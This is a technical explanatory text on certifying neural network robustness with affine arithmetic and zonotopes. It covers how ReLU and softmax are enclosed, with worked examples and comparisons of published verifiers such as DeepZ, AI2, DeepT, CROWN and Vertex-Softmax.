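Stolfi and de Figueiredo handle nonlinear operations by approximating the result with an affine function of the noise symbols, then adding a new symbol for the error. With n symbols, this leaves n + 1 coefficients to choose. To keep the calculation simple, they consider only approximations that are affine functions of the operation's inputs. For a ReLU, the approximation is then a straight line sx + c. The coefficients of the existing noise symbols are all multiplied by s, and only s and c remain to be chosen.

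Take a slope s between 0 and 1 and consider the gap ReLU(x) − sx. For negative x the gap is −sx, which falls to 0 as x rises to 0. For positive x it is (1 − s)x, which rises again. The smallest gap is therefore 0, at x = 0, and the largest is at one of the two ends:

- at x = l, the gap is −sl
- at x = u, the gap is (1 − s)u.

Let h be the larger of these two numbers. The graph of ReLU then lies between the parallel lines sx and sx + h. These lines and the vertical lines at l and u form a parallelogram with area h(u − l).

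Singh and colleagues choose the slope that makes this area as small as possible. For small slopes the gap at u is larger, and the area is

(1 − s)u(u − l),

which shrinks as s grows. For large slopes the gap at l is larger, and the area is

−sl(u − l),

which grows with s. The minimum is where the two gaps are equal. Solving (1 − s)u = −sl gives the slope

λ = u/(u − l).

A negative slope or a slope above 1 would make the strip thicker. At slope λ, the strip's area is −ul, twice the area of the triangle. In the running example, with l = −1 and u = 3, the best slope is 3/4 and gives an area of 3, compared with 12 at slope 0 and 4 at slope 1.

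### The new affine form

At slope λ, the gap at both ends is −ul/(u − l). Half of this is

μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The middle line of the strip is λx + μ, and the true output differs from it by at most μ. With a fresh noise symbol ε′, the affine form of the output is therefore

y = λx + μ + με′.

This rule is the minimal-area enclosure. The program multiplies the centre and all coefficients of x by λ, adds μ to the centre, and appends a new symbol with coefficient μ. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of symbols in the form. Each unstable ReLU adds a symbol, so the affine forms grow longer from layer to layer.

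The rule is sound if, for any input in the region, some choice of symbol values makes every affine form equal to the true value of its neuron. The earlier steps are sound, so such a choice exists for the old symbols. The true x therefore lies between l and u, so the gap ReLU(x) − λx lies between 0 and 2μ and equals μ + μe for some e between −1 and 1. Setting ε′ = e makes the new form equal to the true output. The old symbols keep their values, so all other forms remain correct.

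The proof requires a new symbol ε′ for each ReLU. If two ReLUs shared a symbol, one value of e would have to fit both errors, and in general no such value exists. The proof assumes nothing about x except that it lies between l and u, so a program may take l and u from any sound method, including one that gives tighter bounds than the affine form.

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, still use this rule as the standard one for ordinary ReLU networks. They contribute a similar strip for networks that store numbers with few bits. The activation function in these networks is a staircase with a flat part at each end, and one new symbol covers both the rounding and the flat parts.

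### An older idea under another name

The minimal-area enclosure uses the Chebyshev approximation, which is the straight line that approximates a function over an interval with the smallest maximum error. Affine arithmetic used this approximation long before anyone applied it to ReLU. For ReLU, the line is λx + μ. The function lies μ above the line at l and u, and μ below it at 0, so any change to the line would increase the error at one of these three points.

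Stolfi and de Figueiredo note that for a function of one variable, the Chebyshev approximation always gives the smallest-area parallelogram with vertical sides. In their example, which approximates the square root over [0.25, 1.75], the line 0.5x + 0.4 is off by up to 0.1, while the Chebyshev line, about 0.549x + 0.409, is off by at most 0.047.

The usual alternative is to minimize the range of the new affine form. INTLAB's *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package* lists Chebyshev and Min-Range as the two main modes for nonlinear functions. For the arctangent over [2, 4], Min-Range returns [1.1071, 1.3259], which is the true range apart from rounding.

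For an unstable ReLU, the form with the smallest range has slope 0:

y = u/2 + (u/2)ε′.

The zero-slope form has range [0, u], the same interval that IBP gives, but it contains none of the old symbols, so all dependence on the input is lost. The minimal-area form keeps a fraction λ of each old coefficient, but its range is wider, [λl, u].

Singh and colleagues use the Chebyshev slope for ReLU but a Min-Range slope for the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and for tanh. These functions are S-shaped, so their slope over [l, u] is smallest at one of the ends. If s is this smallest slope, f(x) − sx never decreases, and its values at l and u bound it. The resulting form is

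y = sx + (f(l) + f(u) − s(l + u))/2 + ((f(u) − f(l) − s(u − l))/2)ε′.

The affine form ranges from f(l) to f(u), the same range as the function itself. For a sigmoid with inputs in [−1, 1], it is about 0.5 + 0.197x + 0.034ε′. Most of the variation still depends on x, because the sigmoid is nearly straight there. Using the smallest slope in the same way gives an unstable ReLU a slope of 0, which may be why Singh and colleagues treat ReLU differently.

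### AI2's earlier rule

AI2 does not use a strip. Gehr and colleagues treat each ReLU as a choice between two linear functions and process the coordinates one at a time. For each coordinate, AI2

1. splits the zonotope into a part where the coordinate is at least 0 and a part where it is negative,
2. leaves the first part alone and sets the coordinate to 0 in the second,
3. encloses both parts in one new zonotope, an operation called a join.

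Their example continues the one with four input points and a hexagon around them. After the linear layer, the two coordinates are

x₁ = ε₁/2 + ε₂ − ε₃/2
x₂ = 2 + ε₁/2 + ε₃/2,

and x₁ ranges over [−2, 2]. To select the part with x₁ ≥ 0, AI2 narrows ε₂ from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The result contains every point it should, but also some points with x₁ as low as −1, because the exact part isn't a zonotope. For the negative part, AI2 narrows ε₂ to [−1, 0]. Setting x₁ to 0 then flattens this part into the line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3).

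In this case the segment lies inside the first zonotope, so that zonotope is already the join. The second ReLU is always active because x₂ is at least 1. In the final set, the second output is never smaller than the first, which is the property to be proved. The set still includes negative values for the first output, although a ReLU cannot produce them.

The minimal-area enclosure does worse on this example. With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are 1/2, and the second output minus the first is

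1.5 + ε₁/4 − ε₂/2 + 3ε₃/4 − ε₄/2.

Its lower bound is −0.5, so the proof fails. AI2's rule depends on the shape of the whole zonotope, whereas the strip depends only on l and u.

The example favours AI2, however, because the join is trivial. In general the flattened part sticks out of the other part, and AI2 has to find a new zonotope that contains both. There is usually no smallest such zonotope, so AI2 has to compromise at every unstable ReLU. Singh and colleagues attribute both the slowness and the imprecision of AI2's rule to the join. In their comparison on a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, their verifier, DeepZ, was much faster than AI2 and proved more images robust.

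The split-and-join rule has the advantage of working with boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra. AI2 also uses it for max pooling, with one case for each value that might be the largest.

### A rule with an adjustable slope

Krukowski and colleagues derive their ReLU rule in a different way. Let a₀ be the centre of the input form and S the sum of the absolute values of its other coefficients, so that l = a₀ − S and u = a₀ + S. They begin with a line that is 0 at x = l and τu at x = u, where τ is a parameter between 0 and 1. The slope of this line is

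c = τu/(2S).

They then bound the difference between ReLU and the line. It is largest at x = u, where it equals

D₊ = (1 − τ)u,

and smallest at x = 0, where it equals

D₋ = ca₀ − τu/2.

The new form has slope c. The program shifts its centre by (D₊ + D₋)/2 and gives the fresh symbol the coefficient (D₊ − D₋)/2.

Since 2S = u − l, the slope c equals τλ. The lowest difference D₋ simplifies to cl, and the coefficient of the fresh symbol becomes (1 − τλ)u/2. The rule therefore gives the strip of slope τλ from the family above, which is the minimal-area enclosure when τ = 1 and the interval when τ = 0.

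Krukowski and colleagues recommend τ ≈ u/(u − l), because in their experiments it gave reasonably small overestimation and was very fast to compute. But u/(u − l) is λ itself, so their recommended slope is λ². By the formulas above, this choice has the following effects compared with the minimal-area enclosure:

- The area of the parallelogram grows by a factor of 1 + λ, which lies between 1 and 2.
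- The coefficient of the fresh symbol grows by the same factor.
- The old coefficients shrink by a further factor of λ, so less of the dependence on the input survives.
- The lower bound of the output moves from λl to λ²l, which is closer to the true minimum of 0.

The last effect can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose a ReLU with input in [−1, 3] has output y, and the margin is y + 0.6. The minimal-area enclosure gives the margin a lower bound of −0.15, which fails to certify the class. Slope λ² gives 0.0375, which certifies it, and the plain interval gives the true minimum, 0.6. When a margin combines several ReLUs, however, the dependence between them often matters more than the lower bound of each.

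### The running example completed

The network for the larger of two numbers, in which intervals gave [0, 2] instead of [0, 1], is a good first test because it has only one unstable ReLU. Its inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂. The second ReLU is always on and the third always off, so the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], which gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4. The output becomes

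0.75 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃,

with the range [0, 1.5]. Affine arithmetic thus removes half of the excess width. The same identity, max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), also lets a program enclose max pooling with the ReLU rule, three times for a block of four pixels.

In the running example, both ReLUs are unstable:

z₁ = 1 + ε₁ + ε₂
z₂ = 1 + ε₁ − ε₂.

With l = −1 and u = 3, the minimal-area enclosure has λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375. The outputs y₁ and y₂ of the two ReLUs are

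y₁ = 1.125 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.75ε₂ + 0.375ε₃
y₂ = 1.125 + 0.75ε₁ − 0.75ε₂ + 0.375ε₄.

Suppose the next linear layer computes their sum and their difference. In the sum the ε₂ terms cancel, and in the difference the ε₁ terms cancel:

y₁ + y₂ = 2.25 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.375ε₃ + 0.375ε₄
y₁ − y₂ = 1.5ε₂ + 0.375ε₃ − 0.375ε₄.

The sum lies in [0, 4.5] and the difference in [−2.25, 2.25]. The true ranges are [0, 4] and [−2, 2]. Other slopes give wider bounds:

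| Enclosure | Slope | Area | Range of y₁ | y₁ + y₂ | y₁ − y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | – | – | [0, 3] | [0, 4] | [−2, 2] |
| Minimal area | 0.75 | 3 | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 4.5] | [−2.25, 2.25] |
| Slope λ² | 0.5625 | 5.25 | [−0.5625, 3] | [0, 4.875] | [−2.4375, 2.4375] |
| Slope 1 | 1 | 4 | [−1, 4] | [0, 6] | [−3, 3] |
| Intervals | 0 | 12 | [0, 3] | [0, 6] | [−3, 3] |

If the margin were y₁ − y₂ + 2.3, only the minimal-area enclosure would certify the class, with a lower bound of 0.05.

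If the two ReLUs in the example shared a fresh symbol, with ε₃ in place of ε₄, their errors would cancel in the difference and leave 1.5ε₂, which has the range [−1.5, 1.5]. This bound would be wrong, because the true difference is 2 when both inputs are 1.

The area of the parallelogram is only a rough guide to the quality of the final bounds. Slope 1 gives a smaller area than slope λ² but wider bounds on both the sum and the difference. The area also describes only one ReLU at a time. The pairs (y₁, y₂) that the minimal-area forms allow fill an octagon with area about 9.6, slightly more than the interval box's 9. The true set is a pentagon with area 6. The octagon still gives better bounds on the sum and the difference than the box does, because it leaves out the corner (3, 3) and extends beyond the box mainly where outputs are negative.

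Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope instead, but rejected this because it takes too much computation and can't be done one neuron at a time. No rule is best for every network, since the best slope depends on what later layers do with the output. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) therefore offers several rules that balance speed against precision, for use during training. Other methods give the upper and lower lines different slopes, which a single affine form cannot do.

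### Impossible negative outputs

Part of the excess comes from negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. The minimal-area form ranges over [λl, u], which is 2 − λ times as wide as the true range [0, u]. This factor is 1.25 in the running example and approaches 2 as more of the input interval becomes negative.

For a ReLU with input in [−99, 1], λ is 0.01 and μ is 0.495, so the output form ranges over [−0.99, 1] instead of [0, 1]. The fresh symbol alone contributes a width of 0.99, almost the width of [0, 1]. The old symbols contribute another 1, even though each old coefficient is multiplied by 0.01.

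The negative outputs come from the lower edge of the strip, a straight line that must not pass above the corner of the graph at (0, 0). If its slope is positive, it lies below zero for every negative x. Debbas and colleagues also test adding the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x to cut off the impossible parts, but the result is no longer an ordinary zonotope.

### Errors that are not really independent

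A second loss arises when several ReLUs feed the same neuron. As with products of noise symbols, the old symbols determine the new one that each ReLU introduces, but affine arithmetic treats it as independent, as Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out.

In the running example, the sum y₁ + y₂ reaches its upper bound of 4.5 only if ε₁, ε₃ and ε₄ all equal 1, but no input produces these values. When ε₁ = 1, the ReLU inputs are z₁ = 2 + ε₂ and z₂ = 2 − ε₂, both positive, so the gaps between the ReLUs and their lower lines are 0.25z₁ and 0.25z₂. These gaps add up to 1 because z₁ + z₂ = 4. The affine forms allow each gap to be 0.75, for a total of 1.5, which makes the upper bound 0.5 too high.

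For instance, when ε₁ and ε₂ are both 1, z₁ is 3 and z₂ is 1. The true value of ε₃ is then 1, and that of ε₄ is −1/3. Substituting these values into the affine form of the sum gives 4, the correct result.

Athavale and colleagues describe the same loss geometrically. Each fresh symbol adds a dimension to the noise cube. The true inputs occupy only a bent surface in this cube, because the old symbols determine the new one. The zonotope is the projection of the whole cube, including parts no input reaches. With hundreds of unstable ReLUs in a layer, a bound uses the worst value of every fresh symbol at once, even if no input makes more than a few of them extreme.

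### How the loss compounds

The error from a ReLU in one layer makes the errors in later layers larger. Suppose the next layer of the running example contains a ReLU with input 4.2 − (y₁ + y₂). The true range of this input is [0.2, 4.2], so the ReLU is always on and is linear over the whole region. The affine form gives [−0.3, 4.2] instead, so the program treats the ReLU as unstable and adds an unnecessary new symbol with coefficient 0.14.

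A chain of ReLUs without any linear layers between them isolates this effect. Applying ReLU to the output of another ReLU changes nothing, and interval arithmetic loses no precision in this chain. But the affine form of y₁ ranges over [−0.75, 3], so a program that relies on this range alone encloses the second ReLU again, with slope 0.8, and the third with slope 5/6. After k ReLUs, the coefficient of ε₁ is 3/(3 + k), which falls to 1/2 after three ReLUs and to 1/4 after nine.

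Smaller input regions reduce the loss. For a smooth function, halving a small input range divides the error by about four. A ReLU has a kink at zero, and for an input in [−r, r] the coefficient μ is r/4, so halving r only halves μ and the error remains the same fraction of the input range. If the ReLU's input is not zero at the centre of the region, a small enough region makes the ReLU stable and removes its error completely. In general, μ is at most one eighth of the width u − l, and it reaches this value when zero is the midpoint of the interval.

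### Combining affine and interval bounds

Affine arithmetic is exact for linear layers, so one might expect its bounds always to lie inside the interval bounds. With unstable ReLUs this is false. Removing the constant 1 from both neurons of the running example gives

z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂
z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂.

Both range over [−2, 2], so λ and μ are 1/2. The ReLU outputs are

y₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃
y₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄,

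and their sum is

y₁ + y₂ = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

Affine arithmetic therefore bounds the sum by [−1, 3]. Interval arithmetic bounds each output by [0, 2] and the sum by [0, 4]. The affine upper bound is tighter because the ε₂ terms cancel, but the interval lower bound is tighter because interval arithmetic excludes negative outputs.

Both bounds are sound, so the true sum lies in their intersection, [0, 3]. A program can take this intersection for every neuron with little extra computation. After each ReLU it records the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u), applies the interval rule to the next linear layer, and keeps the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds.

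The program must still carry the affine forms forward, but it can use the tighter l and u in the next ReLU. If the sum above enters another ReLU, the program would treat that ReLU as unstable under the affine bound alone and add a symbol. With the lower bound of 0 from the intervals, the ReLU is always on, so the program copies the form without further loss. In the same way, intersection prevents all loss after the first ReLU in the chain.

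Even after the intersection, treating the fresh symbols as independent leaves the bound loose. The true range of y₁ + y₂ is [0, 2], so the upper bound of 3 is too high. When ε₁ = 1, the two gaps between the ReLUs and their lower lines always add up to 1, but the affine forms allow a total of 2.

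## How is softmax enclosed?

Softmax needs no enclosure if only the predicted class matters. It preserves the order of the logits, so the calculation can stop after bounding the differences between them.

Bounds on softmax itself matter in two situations. One is when someone relies on the probabilities, for example in a system that passes a case to a human whenever the top probability is below 0.5. The other is attention, the central operation of transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), with one vector per token. From these vectors, an attention head computes a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token, all by linear maps. It then

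1. computes a score for each pair of tokens, Qᵢ·Kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the query vectors,
2. applies softmax to the scores of token i, which gives weights that add up to 1,
3. returns the weighted average of the values Vⱼ.

Later layers use this average, so a program that bounds a transformer cannot skip softmax. It also has to multiply affine forms in the first and third steps.

### Two logits that share a symbol

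Suppose a classifier with two classes has the logits

z₁ = 2 + ε₁
z₂ = 1 + ε₁ + 0.1ε₂.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves softmax unchanged, so ε₁ has no effect on the probabilities. In affine arithmetic, ε₁ cancels when the logits are subtracted, leaving z₁ − z₂ = 1 − 0.1ε₂, which lies in [0.9, 1.1]. With two classes, the first probability is the sigmoid of this difference, 1/(1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))), so it lies in [0.711, 0.750]. Separate intervals for the logits, [1, 3] and [−0.1, 2.1], allow any difference from −1.1 to 3.1 and bound the same probability only within [0.250, 0.957].

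The same trick works for any number of classes. Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by exp(zᵢ) gives

pᵢ = 1/(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all rivals j. This probability falls whenever one of the differences rises. If affine arithmetic bounds each difference by [lⱼ, uⱼ], then pᵢ lies between 1/(1 + Σ exp(uⱼ)) and 1/(1 + Σ exp(lⱼ)). For a threshold on a final probability, that is often good enough.

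But the result is an interval, which loses how the probability depends on the noise symbols. That dependence matters in attention, because the weights vary with each other and with the values they multiply. The following methods all try to keep some of it.

### Linearising at the centre

Krukowski and colleagues replace softmax by its tangent at the centre of the logits. Write the logits as z = x + Lt, where x holds the centres, L the coefficients and t the noise symbols, and let s = softmax(x). The derivatives of softmax form the Jacobian matrix J, with entries sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on the diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere. The new affine forms are

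p = s + JLt + error,

with a fresh noise symbol for the error in each output. Each row of J sums to zero, so a symbol with the same coefficient in every logit drops out of the linear part, as it should.

The error comes from the curvature of softmax. By Taylor's theorem, it is at most half the largest value of |tᵀHᵢt| over the noise cube, where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of output i with respect to the noise symbols. Krukowski and colleagues leave out the factor 1/2, so their bound is sound but twice as large as it needs to be.

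They bound the second derivatives in interval arithmetic, which brings back the dependency problem. The derivatives contain products such as s₁s₂, and multiplying separate ranges for s₁ and s₂ ignores that one falls as the other rises. To reduce this loss, they write each product as a single fraction, which for two classes is

s₁s₂ = 1/(exp(z₁ − z₂) + 2 + exp(z₂ − z₁)).

In the two-logit example, the true range of this product is [0.187, 0.206]. Multiplying the ranges gives [0.178, 0.217], and using the single fraction gives [0.185, 0.209].

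With M logits and N noise symbols, the single fraction takes on the order of M²N operations, compared with MN for multiplying the ranges. Products of three probabilities, which also occur, take M³N by the same count. Krukowski and colleagues point out that M is usually small because they apply softmax only at the end of a network. The extra work hardly matters for ten classes, but it would for attention over several hundred tokens.

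Subtracting one logit from every logit before the calculation also seems advisable. In the example, the exact second derivatives with respect to ε₁ are zero, but they are sums of terms that cancel, and interval arithmetic does not capture the cancellation. The subtraction removes ε₁ and leaves softmax unchanged.

For small regions the method is very accurate. In the two-logit example it gives

p₁ = 0.7311 − 0.0197ε₂ + 0.0005ε₃,

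using the exact maximum of the second derivative and the factor 1/2. But the error grows with the square of the region's width. If z₁ − z₂ ranges over [−3, 3], the tangent alone runs from −0.25 to 1.25, and the error term widens this to [−0.68, 1.68], which is worse than knowing nothing except that p₁ is a probability.

### Exponentials and a reciprocal

DeepT, the transformer verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, splits the softmax formula 1/(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zᵢ)) into simpler functions and encloses each in turn. The published code of boundlab, a Python library for bounding neural networks, uses the same decomposition. According to its documentation, the main advantage over the usual formula is that the program never has to multiply two affine forms. Subtraction and summation are exact, so only the exponential and the reciprocal need enclosures.

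Both functions are convex, and their enclosures work like the strip for ReLU. *PaRoT* (2020) explains that for any convex or concave function, the smallest parallelogram around the graph has the same slope as the line between the graph's endpoints.

For the exponential over [l, u], this slope is

λ = (exp(u) − exp(l))/(u − l).

The lower line of the strip touches the curve at t = ln λ, and the upper line passes through both endpoints. For the reciprocal over [l, u] with l > 0, the slope is −1/(lu), and the lower line touches the curve at the geometric mean √(lu).

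In the two-logit example, z₂ − z₁ lies in [−1.1, −0.9], and the exponential rule gives a denominator of

1.3688 + 0.0368ε₂ + 0.0009ε₃.

The reciprocal then turns this into

p₁ = 0.7308 − 0.0197ε₂ − 0.0005ε₃ + 0.0003ε₄,

with the range [0.710, 0.751]. This is almost as tight as the tangent method, and it avoids second derivatives.

The outputs of softmax add up to 1, but separately enclosed outputs need not. DeepT uses this condition to tighten its bounds. Suppose the forms for two probabilities are

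p₁ = 0.6 + 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂
p₂ = 0.4 − 0.1ε₁ + 0.05ε₃.

The softmax outputs add up to 1 only if 0.1ε₂ + 0.05ε₃ = 0, so ε₂ = −0.5ε₃. Substituting this removes ε₂ and narrows the range of p₁ from [0.4, 0.8] to [0.45, 0.75]. The substitution is sound because the true values of the symbols always satisfy the condition.

Bonaert and colleagues used DeepT to certify transformers on long sequences in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. They report that checking all the combinations one by one would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

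### When the denominator reaches zero

In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) object that this decomposition fails on wide sets of logits. The true denominator is always greater than 1, but its enclosure can include zero, and then the reciprocal has no finite bound.

The objection is correct for the minimal-area rule. The lower line of the exponential's strip is λ(1 + x − t), where t is the point at which the line touches the curve. This line is negative at x = l when t > l + 1, which happens once the interval is wider than about 1.75. With two classes and a difference centred on zero, the denominator's range reaches zero at a half-width of only about 1.4. For a difference in [−3, 3], the range is [−9.7, 21.1]. Each additional rival class can add another negative term to the lower bound.

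DeepT avoids the collapse by accepting an enclosure with a larger area. According to the comments in boundlab's code, DeepT's reciprocal rule moves the point of contact to at least u/2 + 0.01. The tangent of 1/x at a point t is positive at u exactly when t > u/2, so this keeps the output positive. The exponential rule in boundlab similarly falls back to the plain interval [0, exp(u)] when the tangent can't guarantee a suitable lower bound.

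A program can also keep the reciprocal's input range above zero by replacing the lower end of the affine range with 1 + Σ exp(lⱼ), which is never below 1. This is valid because, as with ReLU, the input range may come from any sound method. The softmax code that boundlab uses for a different family of sets makes this replacement.

So the range need not collapse, but most of the dependence on the logits is lost. The earlier difference in [−3, 3] can be written as 3ε₁. If the exponential's lower line touches the curve just below l + 1 and the reciprocal follows DeepT's rule, the probability gets the range [0.000, 0.999]. The coefficient of ε₁ is only 0.004, less than one percent of the range's half-width. The fresh symbols account for the rest, so an interval would have been almost as useful.

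With two classes, a program can avoid both steps by applying the sigmoid rule of Singh and colleagues to the difference of the logits. For the wide example, this returns the exact range, and the coefficient of ε₁ is 0.136, about 30 percent of the half-width.

| Enclosure of p₁ | Difference in [0.9, 1.1] | Difference in [−3, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.711, 0.750] | [0.047, 0.953] |
| Tangent at the centre | [0.711, 0.751] | [−0.683, 1.683] |
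| Exponential and reciprocal, minimal area | [0.710, 0.751] | no finite bound |
| Exponential and reciprocal, kept positive | [0.710, 0.751] | [0.000, 0.999] |
| Sigmoid of the difference | [0.711, 0.750] | [0.047, 0.953] |

### Polynomials through log-sum-exp

Xie and Alanwar extend the sigmoid idea to more classes. With three classes, let d₁ and d₂ be the logits of the two rivals minus the logit of class i. Then

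pᵢ = sigmoid(−S), where S = d₁ + softplus(d₂ − d₁)

and softplus(x) = ln(1 + exp(x)). The quantity S equals ln(exp(d₁) + exp(d₂)), which is why this route is known as log-sum-exp. It contains no reciprocal of an enclosed quantity, so there is no denominator whose range could include zero. Both functions are also increasing, so the program can cut each result back to the function's true range.

Xie and Alanwar enclose softplus and the sigmoid by polynomials instead of straight lines, and store the result as a polynomial zonotope, which keeps products and powers of noise symbols. They say this is the first polynomial enclosure of softmax with proved error bounds.

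A Taylor polynomial matches the function closely at the centre of the interval but may be far off at the ends, while a Chebyshev polynomial spreads the error over the whole interval. For the sigmoid over [−4, 4], the Taylor polynomial is off by up to 0.82 at degree 4 and 2.1 at degree 8, compared with 0.031 and 0.0018 for the Chebyshev polynomial. The Taylor error grows with degree here because the sigmoid's Taylor series at zero converges only up to a distance of π. The tangent method of Krukowski and colleagues is a Taylor approximation of degree 1, so it can also be far off near the edges of wide sets.

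To test the enclosure, Xie and Alanwar took three logits centred on 1.5, 0 and −1 and let each vary by up to r. They then looked for the largest r at which the bounds still prove that the first probability is the highest:

| Method | Largest certified r |
|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.750 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.456 |
| Taylor, degree 1 | 0.576 |
| Taylor, degree 8 | 0.612 |
| Chebyshev, degree 1 | 0.614 |
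| Chebyshev, degree 2 | 0.654 |
| Chebyshev, degree 8 | 0.613 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first one or two polynomial degrees. Beyond that, the program has to discard so many terms to keep the set manageable that a higher degree no longer helps. For certifying a class, comparing the logits directly works better than any of these methods and gives 0.750 exactly. Xie and Alanwar present the experiment as a stress test of the enclosure.

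A second experiment tested a property that does depend on the probabilities. It measured how much the logits of a trained three-class classifier with 90 percent accuracy may vary before the bounds can no longer prove that the winning probability stays above 0.5. On average, the Chebyshev enclosure allowed 1.23 times as much variation as a Taylor enclosure of the same degree.

### Products of queries and keys

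An attention score multiplies two uncertain quantities. Let A and B be affine forms with centres a and b and half-widths r_A and r_B. Then

AB = aB + bA − ab + (A − a)(B − b).

The first three terms are affine. The last is at most r_A·r_B in size, so boundlab replaces it with a fresh symbol with this coefficient. For a dot product, the program adds up the error bounds of all the terms and uses one fresh symbol for the total. When the query vector is long, this total includes many errors, each at its worst value.

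The rule ignores any symbols that A and B share. In the earlier example x(10 − x), it does not use the fact that the squared term is never negative, even though this would give the exact range. Huang, Wei and colleagues instead bound the product of two numbers by quadratic functions and then derive affine bounds from these, with parameters that a program can tune.

The same rule applies to the products of attention weights and values. The exponential and reciprocal steps add new symbols to the weights, and in a deep transformer the number of symbols grows so quickly that DeepT has to reduce it during propagation.

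### The best possible bound from separate score intervals

Other researchers have tightened softmax bounds without affine forms. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derived convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds from both the exponential-reciprocal and the log-sum-exp formulas. These curved bounds suit convex optimisation and are tighter than the linear bounds of earlier work on transformers. *GaLileo* (2024) keeps linear bounds but derives them for softmax as a function of all its inputs, instead of for one component function at a time. It certified regions up to 3.24 times as large as an earlier linear method did, in similar running time.

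Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, settled how far one can go when each score has its own interval. They consider the smallest value of a weighted average

c₁p₁ + … + c_Kp_K,

where p is the softmax of K scores and the numbers cⱼ are fixed. In a verifier, cⱼ describes how much the value of token j contributes to the final margin.

Their solution takes three steps:

- Write yⱼ = exp(sⱼ) for each score sⱼ. The average becomes (Σ cⱼyⱼ)/(Σ yⱼ), and each yⱼ has its own interval.
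- If all but one of the yⱼ stay fixed, the average only rises or only falls as the remaining one grows. The minimum therefore occurs with every yⱼ at an end of its interval, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations.
- At the minimum, every yⱼ whose cⱼ is below the average should be as large as possible, and every yⱼ whose cⱼ is above it as small as possible. After sorting the cⱼ, the program only has to try K + 1 places to switch from large to small.

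For example, let c = (0, 1, 4) and let each yⱼ lie between 1 and 2. Setting the first 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the yⱼ to 2 and the rest to 1 gives weighted averages of c equal to 1.67, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.67, so the minimum is 1.2. Sorting takes most of the time, on the order of K log K operations.

The result is exact for the given intervals, so no sound method that uses only the cⱼ and the separate intervals can give tighter bounds. On random test problems with 4 scores, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 18.0 percent of cases, compared with 12.8 percent for the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues. With 32 or more scores, neither method certified any cases, although the exact bounds were still closer to the true minimum than the log-sum-exp bounds.

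They then built the method into CROWN, a verifier that bounds an output by substituting linear bounds layer by layer back to the input. The test networks split small images of handwritten digits into patches and treat each patch as a token. The rates below are shares of the images that the network classified correctly:

| Digits | Tokens | Change per pixel | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
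| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are largest where the score intervals are wide but the task is easy, and they shrink when more layers follow the attention step. For a complete transformer block that classifies small pictures of clothing, using the better of the two bounds for each rival class raised the percentage of all test images certified from 5.6 to 14.0 at a pixel change of 0.02, and from 45.6 to 48.4 at 0.01. None of these networks has more than one block.

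Vertex-Softmax cannot help with the two-logit example. It uses only the intervals [1, 3] and [−0.1, 2.1], and it returns 0.250, the smallest first probability they allow. The much tighter bound of 0.711 requires knowing that both logits contain ε₁. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say a tighter method would have to use such correlations between scores, among other things, and affine forms already record them. But their shortcut doesn't apply directly to affine forms, because changing one noise symbol moves several scores at once, and the average may then rise and fall again.

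### Certifying what an attention head attends to

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these correlations. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the function of its parts, for example by finding that an attention head always attends to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Such findings usually come from single inputs. Zhang and colleagues ask whether they hold for all inputs in a small region.

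Constrained polynomial zonotopes can enclose softmax. They are polynomial zonotopes whose noise symbols must also satisfy given equations. If the queries and keys are affine in the noise symbols, their product is a quadratic polynomial, which the zonotope represents exactly. An equation can then require the attention weights to add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The lower limits add up to 1, so the equation forces the weights to be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whereas the intervals alone would allow the first two weights to be equal.

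To prove which token receives the most attention, they don't need softmax at all, for the same reason that a classifier doesn't. It is enough to show that every rival's score minus the top token's score stays negative. Suppose this difference is

−0.9 + 0.3ε₁ + 0.5ε₁ε₂ − 0.4ε₁².

Replacing each product with a new symbol gives an upper bound of 0.3, which is too loose for certification. Zhang and colleagues lower the bound to −0.1 by noting that ε₁² lies between 0 and 1, so the last term can't be positive. On a small transformer, the number of cases their method certified matched the number in which a search found no counterexample, at all six region sizes they tried. CROWN certified 28 percentage points fewer on average.

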